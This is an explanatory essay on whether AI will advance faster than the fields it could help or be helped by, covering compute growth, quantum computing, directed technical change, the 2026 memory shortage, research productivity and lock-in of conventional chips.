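# Whether AI will outpace the technologies it could help: investment returns, rival kinds of computer and the arrival of AGI

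## What does it mean for AI to outpace the fields it could help?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people normally use intelligence, such as writing a computer program or working out the shape of a protein. Scientists in many fields now use it as a research tool, so progress in AI can speed up progress in medicine, chemistry or physics. Other fields can also help AI. A better computer chip, for instance, makes AI cheaper to build. These fields need not advance at the same speed, and AI may advance much faster than the others. Whether it does depends partly on economics, including where investors put their money and how much improvement it buys, and partly on engineering, because some machines are harder to build than others.

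### Changing the order and predicting it

Writers use much the same words for two different questions about the order in which technologies arrive. One is what governments, funders and scientists ought to do. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the premise that somebody will probably develop any feasible and lucrative technology, even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach that let a self-replicating machine loose in the environment could end humanity.

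Bostrom argued that people can still affect how fast each technology comes and perhaps in what sequence. His strategy, which he called differential technological development, is to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to come before advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He thought a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and the defences against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he meant the strategy as an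 alternative to slowing all technology. Others have since revised the strategy and objected to it.

The other question is which technology will arrive first if nobody tries to change the order. Anyone who wants to follow Bostrom's advice needs at least a rough forecast, because they can't tell whether the order needs changing without some idea of what it would otherwise be. The forecast is also useful to people who don't want to influence the order.

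If powerful AI comes before the technologies that guard against its misuse, people will be exposed to that misuse until those technologies arrive. If it comes before the big advances in medicine, AI may do much of the medical research, and forecasts based on the pace of human researchers will be too slow. If a much better kind of computer comes before powerful AI, AI will advance faster than forecast.

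### The computing behind AI

Most forecasts of AI rely on facts about computing. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers train a network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths whenever the output is wrong. The first stage takes the most computing and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

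Inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions, is a separate expense from training. Each answer costs very little compared with training, but a popular service gives a great many answers, and developers have recently got better results by letting models compute for longer before they reply. The distinction matters for new hardware because a chip could be good at inference but useless for training.

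The chips are mostly GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw computer graphics, which requires a huge number of similar calculations at once, as do neural networks. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. People also use the word for the hardware itself, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it to cover the specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. An AI company has to divide its compute between serving customers, building the next model and doing safety research.

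Compute has grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the growth in compute for training the leading language models at five times a year since 2020. Better chips account for a surprisingly small part of it. The calculation that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023, while the cost of training has climbed 3.5 times a year. Multiply the two and the result is about 5.2, so the larger part of the growth comes from spending more money. (The periods don't quite match, so this is a rough check.)

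Most of the forecasts are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has long used an economic definition: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A good deal of valuable work is physical, so a system could meet the cognitive definition without meeting the economic one, which, read literally, might require capable robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, says that AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation ten years earlier to a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

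### Complementary fields

A complementary field is one whose progress AI could speed up, or whose progress would make AI more capable or more useful.

AI helps medicine much more than medicine helps AI. AlphaFold 3, for example, is an AI model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Researchers can adapt such models to find where a small molecule might bind to a protein, which helps them design drugs. A new cancer drug, however, does not make AI systems faster.

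New kinds of chip would mostly help AI, rather than be helped by it. Optical chips calculate with light, and neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain's wiring. If one of them could do a GPU's work at a tenth of the price, an AI company could train a much larger model on the same budget. But AI also helps chip development, since engineers use it to design chips.

Quantum computing is both a rival kind of computer and a field that AI could help. A quantum computer stores information in quantum-mechanical units called qubits, and for certain problems it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Qubits are error-prone, so quantum computers need circuits that keep working when some of their parts fail. Until now, people have largely designed these circuits by hand, one case at a time. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026)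 used a language model to design them. The model writes a program that defines a circuit, a separate checker tests the circuit, and the model revises the program based on the result. It found working circuits for every type of task they set, and an exhaustive check over possible faults confirmed each one.

It is less clear how quantum computers could help AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in chemistry, proposes that a quantum computer work out the energies of a few molecules that are too hard for ordinary computers. An AI system would then learn from those results and extend them to the millions of atomic arrangements that chemists care about. Spiropulu and Neven (2026) report a related early result, in which a quantum processor called Willow efficiently carried out a calculation that helps researchers learn the structure of molecules and solids. They call it the first known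 algorithm relevant to AI on which a quantum computer has beaten classical supercomputers.

Both of these would give AI better data about molecules, but they wouldn't make a language model cheaper to train, which is what people usually have in mind when they imagine quantum computers speeding up AI. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) gives little reason to expect this, because the likely uses of quantum computers remain specialised and GPUs have meanwhile improved a great deal. The paper also suggests that researchers may discover useful quantum algorithms much faster once they have reliable machines to experiment on.

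### Three ways of being ahead

Someone who says that AI is outpacing another field might mean that AI improves by a larger factor each year, or that it will reach some stated milestone first. They might also mean that the other field won't be ready when somebody needs it, which depends as much on when it is needed as on how fast either technology improves.

Yearly growth rates depend heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and calculation per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Epoch AI's index of what the best models can do rises by 14 points a year. A field that triples its performance every year is therefore slower than AI on the first of these figures and faster on the next two. It's not obvious how to compare it with the last, which is measured in points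 added rather than as a multiple.

Even with the unit fixed, the three measures can give different answers. Suppose a new kind of chip does a hundredth as much calculation per dollar as a GPU at the end of 2026, but improves threefold a year while GPUs continue to improve 1.49-fold. The new chip is well ahead on yearly rate. The gap shrinks by a factor of about two each year (3 divided by 1.49), so the chip catches up after roughly six and a half years, in the middle of 2033. If AGI arrives in 2030, on GPUs, AI is ahead by more than three years on order of arrival.

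Readiness depends on one more date. Very large data centres take about two years to build, by Epoch AI's figures, so the first one full of the new chips would open in the second half of 2035. If the demand that GPUs cannot meet comes in 2036, the chip is ready in time, and it hardly matters that AGI got there first. If the demand comes in 2031, the chip is more than four years late. Nothing about the chip is different in the two cases. (All the numbers for the new chip are invented, and real technologies seldom improve at a constant rate for that long.)

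Something similar has happened in quantum computing. On October 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5, working with an automated evaluator, had found more efficient designs for eight quantum routines. One of them does arithmetic on elliptic curves, the mathematics behind much of today's encryption, and uses about 17 times fewer demanding operations than an earlier design. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that this comparison is flattering, because the earlier design aimed to use as few qubits as possible, and other designs already used fewer operations but needed many more qubits. Even so, this is a large gain from a single piece of work. But nobody yet has a large quantum computer that could run the routine reliably, so the gain hasn't changed the order in which AI and quantum computing are arriving.

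Being ready for quantum computers mostly means having defences against them. Cryptographers have been designing encryption and signature schemes to withstand quantum computers, and these need to be sound before quantum computers can break the schemes now in use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens one of the new schemes, a digital signature scheme called HAWK. The attack affects no system in use, and it is best to find a scheme's flaws before anyone relies on it. Still, cryptographers now have one fewer defence than they thought, without any improvement in quantum computers.

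### Reliable quantum computing or AGI first?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019) end *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* with a list of open problems, including "Can we expect humanity to develop reliable QC [quantum computing] before AGI?" They also ask how developments in each field would affect the other. One route they consider is indirect. Quantum computers might be good at materials science, and better materials might improve the ordinary computers that AI runs on.

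Their first question is about order of arrival, so answering it requires two recognisable milestones. Reliable quantum computing is a reasonably clear one, but AGI is not. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) treats the briefing as marketing. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained the model, so Huang is not a neutral judge. Many researchers disagree with him, and Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* attributes much of the dispute to the lack of an accepted definition. If Huang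 is right, AGI came first and the 2019 question is settled. On a stricter definition, both milestones may still lie ahead, and the order is still open.

How the fields affect each other could matter more than which arrives first. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), a paper about the encryption that protects web traffic, says the biggest improvements in quantum computing are likely to come from using AI, and later AGI, to design quantum algorithms and machines. If so, an early AGI would bring reliable quantum computing sooner too, and the gap between them might be short even if AGI came first.

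## Why do some technologies attract more money and improve faster than others?

Companies fund most industrial research with money from customers. Nvidia sells GPUs, spends part of the income on designing better ones, and then has a better product to sell. Suppose two chip firms each put a fifth of their sales into research. One sells $10 billion of chips a year and spends $2 billion on research, while the other sells $100 million and spends $20 million. Unless the small firm gets far more out of each dollar, the big firm's chips will improve more, its sales will pull further ahead, and next year's research budgets will be even less equal.

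A field with nothing to sell does not benefit from this loop. Its researchers depend on grants or on investors who expect sales later. The loop can also stall for a big firm, either because customers already have all the performance they want or because extra research no longer achieves much.

Firms choose research by its private return, the profit they expect to make from it. The social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses. It may be much higher than the inventor's profit if competitors copy the idea, or lower if the product pollutes.

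Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out what happens when researchers follow private returns in an economy with a dirty sector and a clean one. The dirty sector starts ahead, so improving it pays better, and researchers go on improving it until the environment passes a critical threshold. A carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can prevent this. If clean products can easily replace dirty ones, the government can withdraw its support after a while, because researchers will then choose clean technology for the profit. Delay is expensive, since the dirty technology pulls further ahead in the meantime. (The same difference between private and social returns can leave protective technologies short of money.)

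### Substitutes and complements

The pollution model is one use of a more general theory. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identified two forces that affect what inventors work on. The price effect encourages them to improve whatever is scarce, because it sells at a high price. The market-size effect encourages them to improve whatever is abundant, because more people will use the improvement. These effects oppose each other, and which is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution.

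This elasticity measures how readily buyers swap one thing for another. If the price of coal rises by 1% relative to gas, and buyers respond by cutting their use of coal relative to gas by 4%, the elasticity is 4. Two goods are substitutes if the figure is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Acemoglu and colleagues combine two inputs, Y₁ and Y₂, into a final product Y with this formula, where ε is the elasticity:

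Y = (Y₁^((ε−1)/ε) + Y₂^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

If each input earns what it adds to the product, a little algebra gives the split of spending between them:

spending on 1 ÷ spending on 2 = (Y₁ ÷ Y₂)^(1 − 1/ε)

If the leading technology supplies ten times as much as the laggard and the elasticity is 4, the leader's price per unit is about 56% of the laggard's, so buyers spend 5.6 times as much on the leader. If the elasticity is 0.5, the leader's price is a hundredth of the laggard's, and buyers spend ten times as much on the laggard. The lower elasticity therefore moves research money from the leader to the laggard, even though the quantities are unchanged.

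A head start also matters. In the 2012 model, each scientist picks a sector and tries to improve a machine there. Success raises the machine's quality by a fixed percentage and earns the scientist a one-period patent. The same percentage improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a bad one, so when two technologies are close substitutes, the more advanced one offers inventors both a bigger market and a better starting point.

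An optical chip that does the same calculations as a GPU is a substitute for it, and the theory predicts that most of the money will go to GPUs, even without lock-in. Memory chips are complements to GPUs. A quantum computer is a substitute if it competes with GPUs for a chemistry calculation, but a complement if it produces data for training an AI system, in which case AI companies have a reason to pay for it.

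The elasticity can also change as a technology matures. Acemoglu and colleagues say that renewable energy would be highly substitutable for fossil fuels if people could store and transport it efficiently. By the same reasoning, an optical chip that can't run existing software is a poor substitute for a GPU, however fast it is.

### The memory shortage

Companies building AI data centres ran badly short of memory chips in 2026. A GPU needs memory that can feed it data quickly, so manufacturers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they make by stacking ordinary memory chips in 12 to 16 layers. An Nvidia Rubin GPU carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM. If the memory is too small or too slow, the processor sits idle, a problem engineers call the memory wall (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*).

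According to the memory maker Micron, making one bit of HBM uses factory capacity that could have made about three bits of conventional memory. If a factory that could make 100 units of conventional memory switches 30 units' worth of capacity to HBM, it makes about 10 units of HBM and 70 of conventional memory, or about 80 in all.

Memory prices have risen about as sharply as the theory predicts for a scarce complement. Revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory and the one used to make HBM, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. AI companies kept buying because they can't use GPUs without memory.

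The high prices have drawn investment into memory, but output has not yet risen much. Samsung and SK Hynix are both investing more in chip factories, but they expect shortages to last for years (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Demand is still surging, and more complex manufacturing limits how quickly new capacity can open. The theory of directed technical change predicts where the money will go, but the investment can take years to produce results.

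The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a technology that lags behind and holds back the rest. In a 1985 interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he said he took the term from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where the Germans had pushed a bulge into the French line and the French concentrated on correcting it. The filaments in Thomas Edison's lighting system were a reverse salient because they didn't last, and nobody could fully develop the system until they were fixed. Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck", which he thought too rigid. He compared technology to a military front, where some stretches advance while others fall back.

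Edison's system also shows that the money may go to an alternative instead of into improving the lagging part. His direct current was expensive to send over long distances. He tried a three-wire system and different arrangements of generators and storage batteries, but none fully solved the problem. Alternating current, a rival system, did. Something similar could happen with memory. Majestic Labs, for example, is designing computers with much larger pools of memory that use cheaper alternatives to HBM. If these work, some of the money attracted by the shortage will go to HBM's competitors.

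Part of a technology sometimes lags for reasons that have little to do with money. Hughes found that large electricity networks spread slowly in Victorian England because people valued their local governments, and having many separate local governments didn't suit a big, integrated system. Offering more money for generators would have made little difference.

### What research effort buys

Money speeds up a technology only if it buys improvement, and a dollar buys more in some fields than in others. Economists often describe this with an idea production function:

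growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of calculations that a dollar of chips performs. S is the research effort, usually measured as the number of researchers, or as the research budget divided by a researcher's wage. α is a constant that measures how productive research in the field is. λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and if it is less than 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth forever.

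Suppose α is 0.02 and both λ and β are 0.5. With 100 researchers and a technology at level 1, growth is 0.02 × 10 × 1, or 20% a year. When the technology reaches level 4, the last factor falls to one half, and the same 100 researchers achieve only 10%. Getting back to 20% takes 400 researchers, because quadrupling their number only doubles the growth rate. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, is then a quarter of what it was at level 1.

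The growth rate stays steady only if the rise in S^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β), so effort must grow β/λ times as fast as the technology. If a better product raises sales fast enough to pay for the extra researchers, the technology can keep its pace, and otherwise it slows down.

The best-known evidence on this comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found that maintaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found rising effort and falling research productivity in the other industries, products and firms they examined. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews their work alongside other evidence and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder. The blog Nintil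 mentions a 2020 follow-up which suggests that the pattern extends beyond the United States.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, objects to the word "harder". By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added tens of millions of times as many transistors per chip as the first, so it is hardly surprising that it needed more people. On this view, it is odd to expect a team of fixed size to keep delivering the same percentage improvement.

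The objection seems right about the word, but it doesn't change the arithmetic for anyone who wants to forecast percentage growth. In fact, the two figures together make chips look like a remarkably good investment. An 18-fold rise over 25 doublings means that each doubling took only about 12% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, β is about 0.17, far below the 0.5 in the example. A chip industry whose research budget grows 12% every two years could afford that, and the industry's sales have paid for a good deal more. (Both figures are rough, and they may not cover quite the same years.)

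### Falling costs and linked parts

Technologies also get cheaper as people make more of them. In 1936 an engineer named Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell regularly as production increased, and similar patterns have since been found in many industries. Under Wright's law, unit cost is proportional to y^(−α), where y is the total number of units produced so far. (This α is not the one in the idea production function.) *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical value of about 0.32, which means that unit cost falls about 20% with each doubling of total output.

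Suppose a new chip costs $10,000 to make after the first 1,000 units, while a rival of the same quality costs $1,000. If the new chip's cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, it needs a little over ten doublings, or roughly 1.3 million units, to match the rival. Until then, buyers have to pay more than they would for the rival, or the maker has to sell at a loss. If the rival's cost also falls, the new chip will need even more units to catch up.

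It's not clear how much of the fall in costs comes from production itself. If output grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with output (Wright's law) will also fall steadily with time (Moore's law), so both explanations fit the same data. MIT News quotes an engineer, Erin Baker, who was surprised that the two laws fit past data equally well. War production offers one way to separate them, because output changed so abruptly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, in which experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. If that holds more widely, a government that buys a new technology in bulk will make it cheaper, but by less than Wright's law implies.

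Costs also fall much faster for some products than for others. McNerney and colleagues explain this with a model of a product made of many parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of the parts that depend on it. At each step, an inventor picks a part at random, draws new random costs for it and the parts that depend on it, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

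Links between parts make a redesign much less likely to succeed. Suppose a redesign gives each part it changes a random cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and past improvements have brought each part's cost down to 0.1. Redesigning a part that stands alone then has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering its cost. If three parts have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 220.

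Over many attempts, the total cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, as in Wright's law. The exponent is 1/(γd), where d is the number of parts that change together and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ and d are both 1, the cost halves with each doubling of attempts. If γ is 1 and three parts change together, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, which is typical of real industries. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a product with a million independent parts can improve faster than one with ten that all depend on each other.

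In real designs, some parts have many links to other parts and some have few. The parts that are hardest to improve eventually make up most of the cost, and if there are only one or two of them, progress comes in jumps with long waits between. This gives an engineering reason for reverse salients. It also suggests that engineers could make a technology improve faster by redesigning it so that they can change one part without disturbing the others. We can't tell from the model alone whether AI hardware has fewer such links than a quantum computer, but somebody could study this.

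### Improvement rates across 1,757 technologies

Singh and colleagues tried to estimate how fast nearly every technology improves. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and mid-2015, into 1,757 domains. Very few domains have good long-term measurements of performance, so they estimated improvement rates from how central each domain's patents are in the patent citation network. Earlier work on 30 technologies with measured performance had found that domains with more central patents improve faster, with a correlation of about 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted an equation to those 30 technologies and applied it to the rest.

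The average domain improves by about 19% a year, and 82.7% of domains improve by less than 25%. Here are some of the estimates:

| Domain | Number of patents | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network management (client-server software) | 64,666 | 228.8% |
| Network messaging systems | 313 | 196.4% |
| Semiconductor devices | 233,828 | 42.6% |
| Solid-state memory | 48,935 | 41.2% |
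| Medical diagnostics | 49,611 | 23.1% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 30,887 | 13.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 118,270 | 7.1% |
| Enzyme reactions for making and detecting biological molecules | 59,221 | 5.6% |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 118 | 1.9% |

These differences compound. A technology that improves 42.6% a year is about 35 times better after a decade, while one that improves 7.1% a year is only twice as good. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the version published in 2021 has slightly different extremes, 2% and 216%, but the same overall pattern. The 20 fastest-improving domains in the 2020 version all involve software.

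Singh and colleagues also asked whether domains with more patents improve faster. The number of patents, which they use as a stand-in for research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. An extra 10,000 patents goes with an extra 4.5 percentage points of improvement a year. Pharmaceuticals is the second-largest domain but one of the slower ones to improve. Spending more on a slow field therefore seems unlikely to speed it up much.

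The 2% is only a rough figure. The improvement rates are estimated from patent centrality, which the method adjusts for the size of each patent's class, and this adjustment could hide part of a real link between size and speed. The paper argues that a link could still have appeared, because its domains cut across those classes. Patent counts are also a poor measure of money, since a drug patent may represent far more spending than a software patent. The patent data end in 2015, before most of the current spending on AI.

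Still, these problems probably don't account for a thirtyfold difference between network software and pharmaceuticals. In the idea production function, α and β seem to differ a great deal between fields, and those differences matter more than differences in S. This is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' findings, since they followed the same technologies over time. Chip companies had to keep adding researchers to maintain their pace, but a drug company that hired just as many would not have matched that pace.

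AI consists of software running on semiconductors, which are among the faster-improving kinds of technology, and it also attracts a lot of money.

### How much money each field gets

AI already had far more funding than quantum technology in the 2010s. *Quantum Computing*, Sevilla's report for philanthropists, puts quantum-technology research worldwide at about $1.5 billion and 7,000 people in 2015, and AI at $37.5 billion and about 22,000 experts in 2018. AI had 25 times the money but only about three times the people, or roughly $1.7 million per person compared with $214,000. The comparison is loose because the years differ and the AI budget probably covers a lot besides research.

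Quantum budgets have also grown since then, so the ratio may no longer be 25 to 1. But the sums around AI are now far larger. In a single quarter of 2026, memory makers took in more than five times the 2018 AI figure. Some of that memory went into phones and laptops, but memory is also only part of what an AI data centre needs. Dividing Epoch AI's growth rate for computing power sold by its rate for calculation per dollar (2.5 ÷ 1.49) suggests that buyers spend about 68% more on AI chips each year. A competing field would have to raise its budget by about two-thirds every year to keep the ratio from getting worse.

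Most competing fields can't fund their development from sales. Makers of optical and neuromorphic chips have small markets compared with GPUs, and they depend heavily on investors who expect those markets to grow. Brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in software, has no product to sell, so it has to rely on grants and donations until it does.

### Does AI take money from other fields or pay for them?

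If AI companies outbid other fields for chips, money and people, those fields will slow down while AI speeds up. Economists call this crowding out. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, crowding out is automatic because the number of scientists is fixed, so one sector can gain scientists only if the other loses them. In reality, high pay can bring more people into science, though training them takes years.

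AI has clearly crowded out other buyers of memory chips. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would scale back parts of its consumer PC business to save memory for AI and data centres. By January 2026, memory made up about 20% of the hardware cost of a laptop, up from between 10% and 18% in early 2025, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited by Sharma. Biology laboratories also have to pay these higher prices for new computers, although for most laboratories that is a small part of the budget.

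It is much harder to tell whether AI takes capital and researchers from other fields. A physicist who leaves a quantum computing firm for an AI company is a loss to quantum computing, at least for a while. But some of the companies that have made the most money from computing also pay for quantum research. Sevilla names Google, IBM and Microsoft, and notes that Google publicly justified its spending by pointing to possible uses in machine learning. In Sevilla's view, there was already so much corporate interest that extra money from philanthropists would probably make little difference to quantum machine learning.

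The effect of AI investment on another field probably depends on what that field can offer AI companies. Memory makers sell something AI companies can't do without, and they are getting rich. Quantum computing might be useful to AI one day, so it gets some of the money. A field that competes with AI companies for chips and programmers, but has nothing they want to buy, is more likely to lose out.

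Even then the loss may be temporary. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the current shortage could lead manufacturers to build more factories than they turn out to need. That would hurt the manufacturers, but the biology laboratory could then buy memory cheaply.

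## Why might conventional chips keep their lead over newer kinds of computer?

Conventional computing is digital computing on silicon transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. It includes the GPUs behind most AI, ordinary processors (CPUs) and custom AI chips. A new computing paradigm uses other physical means or another design, as optical and quantum computers do. Researchers sometimes report such a device in the laboratory that beats current chips by a factor of ten or more on some measure.

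Conventional chips might keep their lead even if a new device is better in principle, for four reasons. The new device has to beat the chips on sale when it launches, which will be better than today's. Conventional chipmakers already have factories, design tools, software and trained people. AI researchers have fitted their algorithms to conventional chips, and customers keep paying for the next generation.

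### A moving target

Suppose a laboratory device does ten times as much calculation per dollar as today's conventional chips, but those chips improve by 40% a year. If an equally good product takes five years to reach the market, conventional chips will by then be about 5.4 times better (1.4⁵), and the product will do only about 1.9 times as much calculation per dollar as they do (10 ÷ 5.4). If it takes seven years, conventional chips will be about 10.5 times better and slightly ahead of the product.

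These numbers are illustrative, but 40% is close to the measured rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Calculation per dollar rose 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit. (16-bit numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and AI can usually tolerate them.) Epoch AI, giving more weight to the chips that buyers spent most on, estimates a rise of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

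If conventional chips improve by a fraction g each year, a tenfold lead lasts ln(10) ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

| What the new device does ten times better | Yearly improvement of conventional chips | Years until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar (illustration) | 40% | 6.8 |
| 16-bit calculation per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 40.8% | 6.7 |
| 32-bit calculation per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 31.3% | 8.5 |
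| Calculation per dollar, AI chips sold 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 5.8 |
| 16-bit calculation per watt, best GPU of each year (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 55.4% | 5.2 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 7.8% | 31 |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, is the obvious exception. A device that moved data ten times faster would have decades to reach the market before conventional chips caught up.

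The growth in a single chip's speed is less certain. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts it at 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, while Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 62.3%. The higher estimate covers only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and combines ordinary arithmetic and tensor cores (circuits built for the matrix multiplications in neural networks) into one trend. A tenfold lead in speed over conventional chips would last about seven and a half years at the lower rate and under five at the higher one.

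Conventional chips also improve unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, calculation per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rival kind of computer launched in early 2024 would therefore have compared better with conventional chips than one launched at the end of 2025.

The calculation assumes that the new device does not improve during development. If it improved 10% a year, its tenfold lead would last nearly ten years instead of seven, and if it matched the GPUs' 40%, the lead would never shrink. So the argument depends on the new device improving more slowly than GPUs. That is plausible for a field with no sales to pay for its research, but some young technologies improve very fast because they still have obvious faults to fix.

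### Factories, software and customers

A fast chip can still sell badly. By 2025 the best data-centre GPU from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 16-bit arithmetic and had similar memory, although Nvidia was far ahead at 32-bit. Nvidia still had over 90% of data-centre GPU sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's success to its programming system, CUDA, which is more efficient than AMD's and Intel's equivalents and works with more third-party software.

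AMD makes the same general kind of chip as Nvidia. A company with an optical or superconducting chip would start much further behind than AMD, because it would also need manufacturing methods, design tools and engineers who know how to use them.

Even an ordinary next-generation chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, according to figures cited in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). At 40% a year, conventional chips improve 2.7-fold in three years, so designers have to aim well beyond the performance of the chips on sale when they start.

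Nvidia can afford to keep improving its chips because GPU sales pay for the research. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, trace this cycle of sales and improvement back to military and space buyers, who found even the very expensive early computers worth the price.

### How early adoptions can decide a market

A lead of this kind can start by chance. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how with a model in which technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half are R-buyers, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-buyers, who prefer B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, a new buyer gets:

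| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is greater than b_R, b_S is greater than a_S, and r and s are the value that each earlier adoption adds.

Suppose each buyer initially values their favourite technology at 20 and the other at 11, and each adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value. At first everybody buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random, as if on a coin toss. If A gets five ahead, its extra adoptions are worth 10, which outweighs the S-buyers' initial preference of 9 for B. S-buyers then choose A as well, and B never sells again. In general, A takes the whole market once n_A − n_B is greater than (b_S − a_S)/s, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of adoptions, a_S and b_S are the initial values of A and B to S-buyers, and s is the value each adoption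 adds for them. B has a similar threshold.

With these numbers, each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 25 purchases on average. If the first three buyers happen to be R-buyers, A's chance rises to 80%. This effect is called lock-in. Past adoption gives a technology a hold on the market, which it can keep even after a better one appears.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and technology B is worth 8 plus 2 for each. The first buyer picks A because it is worth more at that point. Every later buyer does the same, because B still has no adopters and is worth only 8. A is worth 20 to the eleventh buyer, but B would have been worth 28 if the first ten had bought it instead.

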